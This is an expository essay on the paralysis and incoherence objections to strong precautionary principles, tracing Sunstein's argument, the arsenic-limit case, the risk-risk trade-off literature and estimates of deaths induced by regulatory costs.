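# The Paralysis and Incoherence Objections to Strong Precautionary Principles

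## What does a strong precautionary principle demand, and what is the charge against it?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for governing activities whose dangers science has not yet established. They share the idea that a lack of full proof does not excuse a government from guarding against a serious threat. In *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle* (2002), Applegate identified two core policies: regulators should prevent harm to health and the environment instead of waiting to repair it, and they should restrict activities with uncertain but potentially serious effects until research has largely settled the uncertainty.

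The principle entered law through West German environmental policy in the 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which Stone's *Is There a Precautionary Principle?* (2001) translates literally as the "principle of prior care and worry". By the time the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), at least fourteen international documents contained some version of it, and the European Community's treaty had made it the basis of environmental policy. The United States never adopted the principle by name, but Congress wrote the idea into statutes such as the Clean Air Act, which requires air standards to leave "an adequate margin of safety".

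Sunstein argued that restricting an activity can cause serious harm, just as leaving it alone can, so a strong rule against risking serious harm forbids every available option, including doing nothing. Whether this paralysis objection succeeds depends a good deal on which precautionary rule is meant.

### The parts of a precautionary rule

Anyone who drafts a precautionary principle has to decide how much evidence of danger triggers it, which harms it covers, and what response it requires.

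Versions of the precautionary principle differ widely in how much evidence they require before action is taken. Ministers of the North Sea states, meeting in London in 1987, agreed that they might have to control discharges of dangerous substances before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link, which removes only the requirement of near-certainty. Some years later, participants at the first European Seas at Risk conference declared that if the worst case is serious enough, even a small amount of doubt about an activity's safety is enough to stop it. Some versions cover only serious or irreversible damage, while others cover any threat to health or the environment.

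Precautionary principles vary most in the response they require. The legal scholar Richard Stewart sorted them into four kinds, which Sunstein reproduced. In the mildest, uncertainty about a risk of substantial harm does not stop a government from regulating it. The second requires regulators to hold an activity some margin below the level at which anyone has found or predicted ill effects. The third requires the best available technology, and the strictest bans the activity outright. Operators escape the technology requirement or the ban only if they can show that their activity presents "no appreciable risk". Sunstein pointed out that one could write a precautionary principle for any regulatory tool, including disclosure. California's Proposition 65, for example, requires firms to tell people when exposing them to carcinogens. A rule can therefore be triggered by slight evidence and still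 require only a warning label.

### Rio and Wingspread

The standard example of a weak precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against them. States may still delay for other reasons, such as a measure costing too much for what it achieves, and nobody has to prove that anything is safe.

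In January 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists at Wingspread, a conference center in Racine, Wisconsin. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) records their complaint that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims to prove afterward what harmed them. In SEHN's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, the participants called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They also put the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity instead of the public.

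Unlike Rio, this version does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible. It also covers human health as well as the environment and omits the words "cost-effective." The largest change is the shifted burden of proof. The organizers explained that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness" and answer for any damage.

The statement has two further sentences, which Sunstein left out when he quoted it. They require the process to be open and democratic, and to include an examination of "the full range of alternatives, including no action". The omission of these sentences matters because they show that the participants expected decision-makers to compare options, which Sunstein accused strong precaution of neglecting. But the participants didn't say how to choose when every alternative, including no action, raises a threat of harm.

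### The version under attack

Sunstein's first article on the subject, *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), counts Wingspread as a strong version, along with the United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature, which says activities should not go ahead while their potential adverse effects "are not fully understood". But Sunstein set out to refute a version he formulated himself, which requires government to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however expensive the regulation. To avoid "palpable absurdity", he added that the risk must be scientifically plausible, so one person's alarm is not enough. The threshold is still minimal, and beyond it there is "something like a presumption" in favor of stringent controls. Combined with the Wingspread burden of proof, this rule gives the strong version, under which regulators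 must restrict an activity with a scientifically plausible risk of serious harm until its proponents show that it is safe.

Sunstein believed that many of the principle's keenest supporters held such a view, and he had at least one very clear example. In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, told a Senate subcommittee that when an activity poses a risk of significant damage and the science is uncertain, decision-makers should prevent it "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Sachs, a law professor who defends a strong principle, disputes this description. He argues that strong precaution requires firms to research and justify the risks they impose on others, without aiming to eliminate all risk or ignoring trade-offs.

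The dispute is partly about what "safe" means, and Sunstein conceded that everything depends on what those who carry the burden of proof must show. If they must prove that no harm will occur, nothing passes. Stone thought this demand extreme on its face and suspected that it would have stopped electricity and perhaps much environmental regulation. If they need only show that they have tested for the risk and found it tolerable, the demand is far more ordinary, and new medicines meet a similar one every year. Blackwelder's wording fits the first reading, and Sachs means something closer to the second.

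The weak version is not in dispute, and Sunstein called it a "truism". People buy smoke detectors and fasten seat belts against accidents they will probably never have, and he thought governments should act the same way. In his view, a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention and a lot of money. He still thought the truism was worth stating. Stone doubted that anyone in the debates over climate or genetically modified crops was demanding full certainty, but Sunstein could cite a 1998 poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure the problem was real.

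He also praised the European Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle. The Commission wanted a scientific evaluation first, measures in proportion to the chosen level of protection, and an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. He thought supporters of the weak version still had to work out how to match the response to the evidence. Slight evidence of harm might justify only more research, better evidence might justify a public warning, and even stronger evidence might justify a restriction.

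### The charge

The objection to the strong version is that it "leads in no direction at all". Sunstein uses nuclear power as one example. Reactors could cause a catastrophe, but a country that bans them may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. Because both courses carry a plausible risk of serious harm, the strong version rules out both and gives an official no guidance in choosing between them.

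The same conflict can arise over a single substance, such as ground-level ozone. Responsible people believe that low levels of it damage health, but there is also some evidence that it reduces cataracts and skin cancer. Sunstein concluded that the principle would appear to require both stringent regulation and no regulation. Critics who call the strong version incoherent often mean that it requires and forbids the same act. Others mean that a precautionary rule violates the axioms of rational choice, the formal conditions that economists and philosophers place on consistent preferences. A rule could have either fault without the other.

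The charge is easy to confuse with some older and weaker complaints.

Stone's main complaint was vagueness. He looked at one representative formula, under which an activity must stop once enough evidence points to probable "unacceptable harm" to the environment, and found that it did not specify how much evidence is enough or which harm is unacceptable. For example, the formula does not settle whether an activity must stop if it has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 million of environmental damage but an expected net benefit, with all risks included, of $10 million. Stone doubted that anyone could state a principle that applied to every risk and was still more useful than "take care". He also reported the worry that trading nations would use so loose a term to disguise protection for their own producers. These are at least partly drafting problems, and clearer wording could reduce them. It would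 not solve Sunstein's problem, because fixing the evidence threshold and the required response exactly makes it even plainer that the strong version rules out both sides of the nuclear choice.

Another objection is that a society that pays to remove every danger, down to those with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, will soon impoverish itself. Sunstein thought some version of this objection "surely convincing" but noted that if precaution leads to a poor and dim future, the principle ought to require precaution against that future too. Defenders can also plausibly reply that people willingly pay more than the expected loss to be free of a large risk. Most would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, although the expected loss from the gamble is only $19.80. Stone described a homeowner who faces an expected fire loss of $200 a year and pays $250 to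 eliminate the risk. A democracy could reasonably buy protection against catastrophe on similar terms. However, the homeowner's premium does not increase the risk of fire, whereas some precautions might themselves kill people. In those cases, risk aversion is a reason to hesitate both about taking the precaution and about forgoing it.

The complaint closest to Sunstein's is that precaution leads to bad results. Frank Cross developed it in a 1996 law review article, "Paradoxical Perils of the Precautionary Principle". Sunstein found much of it persuasive but insisted that his own point was different. Blaming the principle for a harmful ban assumes that the principle selected the ban. On Sunstein's view, the principle ruled out the ban too, and officials chose it only because they considered some risks and overlooked others. He supported this with examples of how governments behave. Europe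 has been more precautionary than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been more precautionary about mad cow disease in beef and blood donations. A general commitment to precaution does not explain either pattern. The two claims are compatible, since a principle that selects no policy when applied to every risk can still do damage when people apply it to only some. But they call for different remedies, and evidence that a particular ban did harm bears directly only on Cross's claim.

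### Where the argument came from

The central thought predates Sunstein's articles by more than twenty years. Within days of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote a letter to *American Scientist*, *Trial Without Error* (1979), defending his earlier claim that "no risk is the highest risk of all". He was attacking a rule that would allow no trials without guarantees against error. Societies can ration risks, he wrote, but "there is no way, including inaction, to avoid them altogether". He quoted the economist Herbert Simon ("Inaction is also action") and insisted that the useful question about nuclear energy was how its safety compared with that of the other sources people could afford.

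Wildavsky's book *Searching for Safety* (1988) expanded the letter into a theory of why societies usually do better to learn from errors than to try to prevent them all in advance. Its publisher, Routledge, lists a chapter called "Opportunity Benefits Versus Opportunity Risks". Sunstein cited the book when he took up the term "opportunity benefits", which means the good, including lives saved, that a society gives up when it restricts an activity.

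Cross's article followed in 1996. Five years later, in *The Precautionary Principle* (2001), the policy analyst Indur Goklany argued that people who would ban any technology that nobody can prove harmless overlook the calamities such bans may create or prolong. He held that these dilemmas are common in environmental policy and that the principle offers no way to resolve them. His conclusion was milder than Sunstein's later one. He tried to complete the principle instead of discarding it, by ranking threats by their nature, size, immediacy, uncertainty and persistence, and by how far people can alleviate them. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who had co-edited a book on trade-offs between risks in 1995, made a related point in "Precaution in a Multirisk World" (2002).

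Sunstein acknowledged all four of these writers. He added the claim that the strong version gives no guidance at all, and a psychological explanation of why so many people think it does. He published the argument in the magazine *Regulation* in the winter of 2002–03 and at full length in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* in 2003. There he declined to offer a replacement and urged only that regulators consider all the risks of a decision, not just a few. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he proposed a narrower precautionary rule for catastrophes.

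## How does the paralysis argument run, step by step?

Sunstein argued mainly through examples, but his argument has a simple logical form with four premises:

1. The strong version forbids any option that carries a scientifically plausible risk of serious harm, until someone shows that the option is safe.
2. Every option carries such a risk.
3. The same rule applies to restricting an activity and to doing nothing about it.
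4. Society must take one of the options.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that the strong version forbids every option. Premise 4 means that a society cannot comply by declining them all. For example, an agency that makes no decision about a pollutant leaves the existing limit in force, and keeping that limit is one of the forbidden options.

Premise 1 restates the strong version, and some binding law comes close to it. The bioethicist Holm, in *Reply to Sandin*, cites a 1992 convention on the Baltic Sea that requires preventive measures when there is "reason to assume" that a substance may harm human health or marine life, damage amenities, or interfere with other legitimate uses of the sea.

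Premise 3 goes beyond the wording of the Wingspread Statement, which refers to "an activity" and its "proponent". A legal limit on a pollutant is not obviously an activity. Sunstein extended the rule to restrictions because its purpose is to protect people from serious harm before the harm is proven. He thought a restriction "hardly precautionary" if it causes deaths that would not otherwise have occurred.

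The argument depends most on Premise 2, which has two readings, as Ahteensuu (2007) noticed in *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms*. It may mean that every action has some chance of causing harm, or only that nobody knows enough to rule harm out. The second reading is much easier to defend, since no one can test for a danger that no one has thought of. But it isn't enough for the argument, because the strong version of the principle applies only to risks with some scientific plausibility, and our failure to rule out a danger is not evidence that it exists.

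Sunstein therefore needed positive reasons to expect harm from restrictions, and he gave them case by case. Some restrictions take away benefits, and others push people toward substitutes that are also dangerous. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to ban asbestos, for example, a court found that many likely replacements were known to cause cancer. A restriction may also cost so much that it damages people's health. Sometimes uncertainty about a single substance is enough to create the conflict. The EPA assumes by default that a toxic substance does harm in proportion to the dose, with no safe level. Some evidence suggests that many such substances are beneficial in small amounts, an effect called hormesis, and where that is true, removing the last traces would make people sicker.

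Sunstein called lost benefits and substitute risks "the rule, not the exception", which is a weaker claim than premise 2. He also approved of "prudent avoidance", which means taking precautions that cost little. A cheap precaution with no plausible side effects would satisfy the strong version, so the argument does not apply to it. Sunstein called it a "conceptual inevitability" that societies are precautionary about some risks and not others. That follows only if precautions regularly carry serious risks, and how often they do is a question of fact.

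### Forbidden, contradictory or silent

Writers draw three different conclusions from the objection, and Sunstein drew all of them. In 2003 he wrote that the strong version "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", and that it offers no guidance. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein (2008) called the principle incoherent because it "bans what it simultaneously mandates". The four premises do not support these three claims equally.

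It follows directly that the rule forbids every option, but deriving a contradiction takes one more small step. If the rule forbids all options except one, and society must take one of them, then the rule in effect requires the one that is left. Suppose the only options are to regulate a substance or to leave it alone. The strong version forbids leaving it alone, so it requires regulation, which it also forbids. Applying the same reasoning to each option in turn makes every option both required and forbidden. A philosopher who believes in genuine moral dilemmas might deny that several prohibitions can together amount to a requirement, but a regulator can hardly do so.

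This is incoherence in the sense of requiring and forbidding the same act. The contradiction appears only when one combines the rule with the fact that every option is risky. As Ahteensuu points out, no common definition of the principle states both that society should take a precaution and that it should not. If even one option were known to be safe, the strong version would permit it.

The conflict also has to arise within a single decision. A rule might require a surgeon to give one patient an antibiotic but forbid a health service to give antibiotics to all such patients, because widespread use breeds resistant bacteria. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel calls this a problem of framing, which any decision rule can have. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, he takes the charge to be that the strong version gives opposite answers to the same question, such as what the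 best practice for prescribing antibiotics is.

The claim that the strong version is silent follows least well, because the strong version forbids every option. A silent rule would not judge the options at all, so an official could choose among them by some other method, such as cost-benefit analysis, without breaking the rule. Adding another method cannot help when a rule forbids everything, since the official will break it whatever they do.

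For the purpose of choosing, though, the two have much the same result. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* defines a decision rule as one that singles out an alternative to which no other is preferred, if there is one, and "otherwise it chooses nothing". A rule that condemns all the alternatives alike also chooses nothing. That is enough to support Sunstein's practical complaint that regulators who consult the strong version will not learn what to do, but his stronger claim that the principle is incoherent requires the extra step.

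### The arsenic limit

Arsenic in drinking water was one of Sunstein's main examples. The Clinton administration set out to lower the American limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, and the dispute continued into George W. Bush's first year in office. Scientists disagreed about the harm from arsenic at such low levels. By Sunstein's figures, keeping the old limit would, in the worst case, cause over 100 deaths a year. The new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives.

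In *The Arithmetic of Arsenic*, Sunstein (2002) concluded that on reasonable assumptions the new arsenic limit would save between 0 and 112 lives, with benefits worth between $0 and $560 million. The annual cost falls well inside that dollar range, so the evidence did not settle whether the rule's benefits would exceed its cost.

The new limit might also kill people. Christine Todd Whitman, then head of the EPA, said in a television interview in April 2001 that natural arsenic reached 700 parts per billion or more in some places in the West and Midwest. She said the cost of removing it had forced some water companies to close, and their customers dug wells and got even worse water.

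The expense may itself be dangerous, because some researchers argue that regulatory costs leave people poorer and that poorer people die younger. One of them estimated one death for every $7.25 million spent, and another study estimated one for every $15 million. At those rates, spending $200 million a year would cause about 28 or 13 deaths a year. Sunstein gave the upper figure as "perhaps as many as thirty". He endorsed none of these numbers and noted that researchers dispute both the effect and its cause.

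Subtracting the possible deaths from the lives saved gives the following range of net lives saved each year.

| Lives saved by the new limit | No deaths from its cost | About 13 deaths from its cost | About 30 deaths from its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | +112 | +99 | +82 |
| 5 | +5 | −8 | −25 |
| 0 | 0 | −13 | −30 |

The new limit might therefore save 112 lives a year or cause 30 additional deaths. Deaths from contaminated wells would lower every figure in the table, but Sunstein did not estimate how many there would be.

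Under the strong version, officials may not keep the old limit, because it carries a plausible risk of more than 100 deaths a year and nobody has shown that it is safe. They may not adopt the new limit either, because it carries a plausible risk of up to 30 deaths a year, plus the danger from the wells, and has not been shown to be safe. The rule also forbids a compromise at, say, 25 parts per billion, because some of the arsenic deaths would still occur and some of the cost would remain.

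An official weighing these figures would notice that the largest possible gain is nearly four times the largest possible loss, and would want to know how likely each is. The strong version treats both risks alike once they are plausible and serious, whatever their relative size or likelihood.

The case against the new limit depends partly on the contested link between spending and deaths, and a defender of the principle might reject that estimate as too speculative. Sunstein anticipated this and said his only point was that reasonable people believe in the link. Under the strong version, minimal evidence is enough to condemn arsenic, so a defender who requires better evidence before condemning the regulation is applying two standards. That may be justified, but it means giving up premise 3. The defender could instead raise the standard for both, but then some risks from low doses of arsenic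 might no longer count either.

### Two other routes to paralysis

Sunstein's version relies on evidence that particular restrictions do harm. The philosopher Neil Manson reached a similar result in 2002 without such evidence. *Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay, summarizes what he called the "catastrophe principle" as the claim that the mere possibility that an activity will end in catastrophe is reason enough to ban it. Manson thought this principle defeats itself. The ban might also end in catastrophe, through some unlikely but possible chain of events, so the principle forbids the ban too.

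Ahteensuu, citing Manson, states the argument in general terms. We cannot be certain that an action will not lead to catastrophe, so perhaps we must prohibit it, but we cannot be certain that prohibiting it will not lead to catastrophe either. The philosopher Gary Comstock applied this reasoning to genetically modified crops and concluded that the precautionary principle commits us both to developing them and to not developing them. Some people fear that the crops could devastate ecosystems, while others fear that a growing population could starve without them.

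The argument resembles an objection to Pascal's Wager. Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite, however small the chance. Critics replied that the same reasoning supports betting on any other god who might reward belief in him and punish everyone else. If a bare possibility is enough to justify a choice, there will always be other possibilities that count against it.

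Manson's argument is simpler than Sunstein's because its version of premise 2 is almost trivially true. Nearly anything might lead to disaster, and the catastrophe principle has no evidence threshold. The argument proves less about the strong version, which does have one. Someone who counts only scientifically plausible catastrophes can dismiss a far-fetched story in which banning a pesticide leads to nuclear war. The argument works against the strong version only when there is real evidence of a catastrophe on each side, as there arguably is with nuclear power and climate change.

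Another version came from medicine. The philosopher Walter Glannon had argued that if people lived much longer, harmful mutations that natural selection had not weeded out might make them, or later generations, sicker. He thought this possibility should "give us pause" before anyone developed life-extending treatments on a broad scale. Harris and Holm (2002), in *Extending Human Lifespan and the Precautionary Paradox*, replied with an example Glannon had used. People with one copy of the sickle cell gene have some protection against malaria, and people with two copies have sickle cell disease. Harris and Holm read Glannon as wanting caution about removing the gene because the protection would be lost. But thousands of people would die of sickle cell disease during the pause. Harris and Holm called this "the paradox of precaution", because caution is supposed to prevent harm but here permits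 harm that should itself make us cautious.

Harris and Holm then tried to find a reading of the principle that works. They began with what they considered a fairly weak formula and narrowed it to harms that are serious, irreversible and impossible to remedy. Their formula still requires measures, such as a moratorium, that effectively prevent the harm, even if it is unlikely and the causal link is weak. This report classifies that as a strong version, so their refutation does not extend to the Rio Declaration.

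Harris and Holm argued that the precautionary principle would leave us paralyzed if we used it as a rule for choosing. Before anyone had grown a genetically modified plant, scientists had theories about how one might do harm but no data to test them. The rule would have stopped the research, so nobody could have collected the data. It would also block each later step. Farmers should not grow a crop commercially until large field trials show whether its genes spread, but large trials also carry risks, as do small trials and laboratory work. They called this an "infinite regress of precaution".

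The regress differs from Sunstein's argument, though the two are often treated as the same. A rule that stops research at every stage paralyzes scientists and may be a terrible rule, but it gives a clear instruction and does not contradict itself. The contradiction appears only when one counts the people who go hungry, or die of sickle cell disease, because the research stopped. Harris and Holm therefore need premise 3 as much as Sunstein does, and the sickle cell example supplies it.

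They also described cases where nobody can tell which option is the cautious one. A committee of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific organization, had urged that the human genome be preserved as "common heritage of humanity", and they took this to be a disguised appeal to precaution. It assumes that evolution will go well for us if we leave it alone. To know whether altering the genome is riskier, we would have to compare evolution's future with and without our interference, which we cannot do. Here the principle does come close to giving no guidance, because people who want to be careful cannot tell which choice is careful.

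In *A Paradox Out of Context*, the philosopher Sandin (2006) defended the precautionary principle against Harris and Holm. He gave the name "argument from absolutism" to the charge that some versions of it, taken literally, prohibit every action and so offer no guidance. The label fits Sunstein's conclusion better than it fits the regress, which leaves at least one course of action open.

### The dilemma

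Someone who accepts any of these arguments might retreat to a weaker precautionary principle. Critics object to that version too, and Steel combines the two criticisms into what he calls the dilemma objection. It holds that the weak version is true but trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty, and that the strong version is incoherent, since it often rules out the steps it recommends.

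Steel states the dilemma in order to answer it, and he thinks earlier defenders had not done so adequately. It is harder for them to answer than the paralysis objection alone, because a successful reply must produce a principle that sometimes tells a government to do something it would not otherwise do, without also telling it not to. Sunstein thought amending the strong version would be self-defeating, because removing the paralysis would make the principle look more and more like an ordinary weighing of benefits against costs.

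The dilemma works only if there is no useful interpretation between the trivial one and the incoherent one. The critics' examples do not establish this, because they come from opposite ends of a wide range of possible rules. A rule that requires some action on moderate evidence and stricter action on strong evidence fits neither description, so critics would need a separate argument against it.

### Where the replies strike

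Defenders of the principle dispute different steps of the argument. Those who appeal to proportionality reject premise 1 because they think a plausible risk calls for a response that matches its size, which is seldom a prohibition. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner also rejects it, but he does so by limiting the principle to a narrow set of cases in which one option could end in disaster and the precaution requires giving up little.

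One response to premise 2 is to set a de minimis threshold, a level of evidence or probability below which a risk does not count. If the threshold is high enough, some options will carry no risk that triggers the rule. The economist Alan Randall, as summarized in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, also doubts this premise. He objects that Sunstein assumes, without saying so, both that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal.

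Critics dispute premise 3 on several grounds. Sandin argues that a precaution is always against a particular danger, identified by the context, and that the principle should be applied only to that danger. Others argue that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it, so harm from an activity counts for more than harm from forgoing it. Still others place the burden of proof on whoever introduces a new danger, not on the regulator. In the replies that Steel reviews, no one disputes premise 4.

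## Do protective regulations create risks of their own?

People propose restricting an activity because they see some danger in it, so premise 2 is easy to accept for the activity itself. It needs more support for the restriction. Sunstein drew his list of lost benefits and substitute risks from a literature on how health and safety rules go wrong. Graham and Wiener supplied the terms used in that literature in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995). The target risk is the danger that regulators set out to reduce, and a countervailing risk is any danger that their own action creates or increases.

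### Four kinds of trade-off

Graham and Wiener sorted countervailing risks by whether the new harm is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Same people | Risk offset (asbestos and its substitutes) | Risk substitution (ozone and skin cancer) |
| Different people | Risk transfer (lead recycling) | Risk transformation (fuel economy and car crashes) |

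The asbestos ban is an offset because it would have replaced one cause of cancer with others. An industry group challenged the ban, and in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned it, partly because the EPA had not considered how toxic the likely substitutes were. The court wrote that the agency "may increase the risk of injury Americans face", but it did not find that the substitutes would kill more people than asbestos. The case is good evidence that the ban carried a plausible risk, but it doesn't show that the ban would have done more harm than good.

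Tightening limits on ground-level ozone may replace one harm with another, which Graham and Wiener called substitution. Ozone damages the lungs, but it may also prevent skin cancer and cataracts by blocking some ultraviolet light, so a tighter limit could harm the same people whose lungs it protects. When the EPA tightened its ozone limit, industry groups sued because the agency had ignored this effect. As the legal scholars Rascoff and Revesz (2002) recount in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, the EPA argued that the Clean Air Act allowed it to consider only a pollutant's harmful effects. In 1999 Judge Stephen Williams called it "bizarre" that a law meant to improve health would make the agency ignore half of a substance's effects on health, and his court sent the question back to the EPA. In its proposed response in November 2001, the EPA said the harm from extra ultraviolet light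 was negligible compared with the health benefits of the new limit. Randall Lutter, whose research the industry groups had relied on, and Howard Gruenspecht objected that the agency had given the scientific evidence too little weight.

Recycling lead batteries can transfer the risk of lead poisoning to people who work at or live near the smelters that recover the lead, because the smelters release some of it into the air. Protecting a forest can similarly shift logging elsewhere. *Risk risk tradeoffs* (2017) cites the American decision to stop logging large parts of the Pacific Northwest to protect the spotted owl, after which buyers imported cellulose from Siberia and from eucalyptus plantations in Brazil.

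Fuel economy standards are the usual example of transformation. Cars that burn less fuel pollute less, but a strict standard can raise the price of large cars, and some buyers will then choose a smaller car or keep an old one. Both are less safe in a crash. One study, co-written by Graham, found that the American standard killed thousands of people a year. Williams wrote a 1992 opinion holding that the highway safety agency had not dealt properly with this possibility. Judge Abner Mikva dissented because he thought the agency had considered the prediction and reasonably rejected it. Rascoff and Revesz add that the people protected from pollution overlap with those put at risk in crashes, since drivers also benefit from cleaner air.

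These cases show that the mechanisms exist, but not how often they operate. Graham and Wiener's book covers nine subjects, including estrogen therapy, older drivers' licenses, drinking water and pesticides, according to Tumney's review, *Risk versus risk*. Because the cases were chosen to illustrate trade-offs, they cannot show what share of regulations have them. Later writers have also made claims about what can happen rather than how often it does. Sherzod Abdukadirov, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, writes that the increase in countervailing risks "may even exceed" the reduction in the target risk.

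The evidence also varies with the number of steps between the rule and the harm, which is how Rascoff and Revesz sort trade-offs. In the most direct cases, the safety measure itself does the damage. American manufacturers once treated children's pajamas with a flame retardant called Tris, which protected children from fire but raised their risk of some cancers. Removing white asbestos from a school can stir up fibers that were doing little harm where they were. The risks from asbestos substitutes and smaller cars involve an extra step, because people have to change what they buy.

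The economist Kip Viscusi argued that safety devices can lull people into carelessness. He found that child-resistant caps on medicines had not reduced poisonings, apparently because some parents left the caps off. Rascoff and Revesz reply that a safety cap might equally remind parents that medicines are dangerous. They add that advocates of regulatory reform usually complain that people overestimate small risks, while the lulling argument depends on people ignoring them. Viscusi's result may be right for medicine bottles but may not apply to anything else.

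### Can a regulation kill by costing too much?

The trade-offs above depend on the details of a product, but the argument behind the estimated deaths from the cost of the arsenic limit, known as health-health analysis, applies to any expensive regulation. Keeney (1994), in *Mortality Risks Induced by the Costs of Regulations*, described how lost income might lead to deaths. People may spend less on safety and health care, suffer stress after losing a job, or smoke and drink more.

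The calculation comes from Keeney (1990), in *Mortality Risks Induced by Economic Expenditures*. He took data on income and death rates, assumed that lower incomes cause the higher death rates, and estimated how much lost income leads to one additional death. The rest is division:

induced deaths = cost of the regulation ÷ cost per induced death

If every $15 million in regulatory costs induces one death, a rule costing $150 million a year would cause 10 deaths a year, so it must prevent more than 10 to save lives on balance. A rule that costs more than $15 million for each life it saves therefore does net harm, which is why economists treat the cost per induced death as a cutoff.

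Keeney's estimate of $7.25 million in regulatory costs per induced death, which other writers and several judges repeated, was in 1980 dollars. Rascoff and Revesz converted it to $14.7 million in 1999 dollars, close to the $15 million that Lutter, John Morrall and Viscusi estimated in 1999. Both of these figures imply about 13 or 14 induced deaths a year from the arsenic limit.

Regulations can cause deaths by lowering people's incomes, which leaves them with less to spend on health. Viscusi (1994), in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria*, estimated how much lost income leads to one death by dividing the value of a life by the share of each additional dollar that people spend on health, rather than by comparing the death rates of rich and poor people. The value of a life here is roughly what people pay in total for precautions that prevent one death among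 them. If that value is $6 million and people spend 10 cents of each additional dollar on health, a $60 million loss of income reduces health spending by $6 million and causes one more death. Viscusi concluded that rules costing $30 million to $70 million per life saved would increase deaths on balance.

Keeney (1997), in *Estimating Fatalities Induced by the Economic Costs of Regulations*, used newer data and got lower figures that varied with who paid. More recently, *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* estimated that the spending that induces one death was between $83.1 million and $133.8 million for 2019. Dividing $100 million by each estimate gives the following numbers of induced deaths.

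| Estimate | Cost per induced death | Deaths per $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Keeney, 1990 (in 1999 dollars) | $14.7 million | about 7 |
| Viscusi, 1994 | $30–70 million | 1 to 3 |
| Keeney, 1997, everyone pays the same amount | $5 million | 20 |
| Keeney, 1997, people pay in proportion to income | $11.5 million | about 9 |
| Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi, 1999 | $15 million | about 7 |
| *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, for 2019 | $83.1–133.8 million | about 1 |

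The estimates are in dollars from different years, which explains part of the spread. But American prices rose only about 50 percent between 1999 and 2019, while the estimated cutoff rose about sevenfold. A regulation that seemed to cause more deaths than it prevented under the older estimates may save lives on balance under the newest one.

The figures also matter because some regulations are very expensive. Reason's *Regulation* (1992) reported Morrall's finding that federal agencies had issued at least nine final rules costing more than $25 million per life saved, and had proposed rules costing up to $72 billion per life. Tengs (1995) compared 587 life-saving measures and found a median cost of $42,000 per year of life saved, but $2.8 million for measures controlling toxic substances. If each death averted saves 20 years of life, the median measure costs $840,000 per life, far below all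 the cutoffs, and the median toxin control costs $56 million, above the older cutoffs and inside Viscusi's range. So the argument counts against few life-saving measures in general, but against quite a lot of the environmental rules that precautionary principles tend to support.

### Doubts about the cost argument

The most basic doubt is whether poverty makes people ill, since illness also makes people poor. Sick people earn less and have higher medical bills. If that explained the whole link between income and death rates, making people poorer would not kill anyone, and Keeney's formula would count deaths that never happen. Keeney openly stated his assumption that lower income causes deaths. Rascoff and Revesz cite a careful attempt to determine the direction of causation that reached no firm conclusion. Viscusi's method avoids this problem, but he had to assume that the health spending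 people give up would have saved lives.

The number of deaths a regulation causes also depends on who pays for it. In Keeney's 1997 estimates, the same regulation causes more than twice as many deaths if everyone pays an equal amount as it does if people pay in proportion to their income. Keeney also found that the deaths fall disproportionately on poor people and minorities, especially Black Americans. Rascoff and Revesz note that if Bill Gates paid $6 million to save a life, his own health would probably not suffer. They conclude that a government worried about induced deaths can either relax the regulation or keep it and move the cost to people who can afford it, so the cost argument alone does not favor relaxing the regulation.

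Compliance spending also pays the people who build pollution controls and clean up waste sites. The economists Paul Portney and Robert Stavins pointed out that if higher incomes lengthen lives, these workers should live longer. A full calculation would include their gains and use accurate costs. Defenders of workplace rules complained that industry exaggerates costs in advance. Reason acknowledged that, according to some analysts who were otherwise skeptical of regulation, the rules on cotton dust and vinyl chloride had cost less than expected.

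Graham and Wiener themselves hesitated to count induced deaths as a countervailing risk. They reasoned that all government spending might cause such deaths by making people poorer, so the deaths have no special connection to safety rules. Rascoff and Revesz answer that other countervailing risks are not special to safety rules either, since many government decisions have dangerous side effects. Their answer seems right for the paralysis objection, which depends on whether a restriction may cause serious harm, not on whether other policies cause the same harm.

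### Benefits that nobody planned

Rascoff and Revesz accept that regulations can have harmful side effects, but argue that analysts who look for these rarely look for helpful ones. They call the helpful ones ancillary benefits, meaning reductions in risks other than the target risk. For example, American limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust were meant to clean the air. By 1989 an idling new car emitted less than a sixtieth as much of the gas as a 1967 model, and a 1994 study found that accidental carbon monoxide deaths from car exhaust had fallen by half, even though there were more people and more cars. Medicine offers examples of both harmful and helpful effects. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in the 1950s and early 1960s, and in 1998 the American drug regulator approved it for a painful complication of leprosy.

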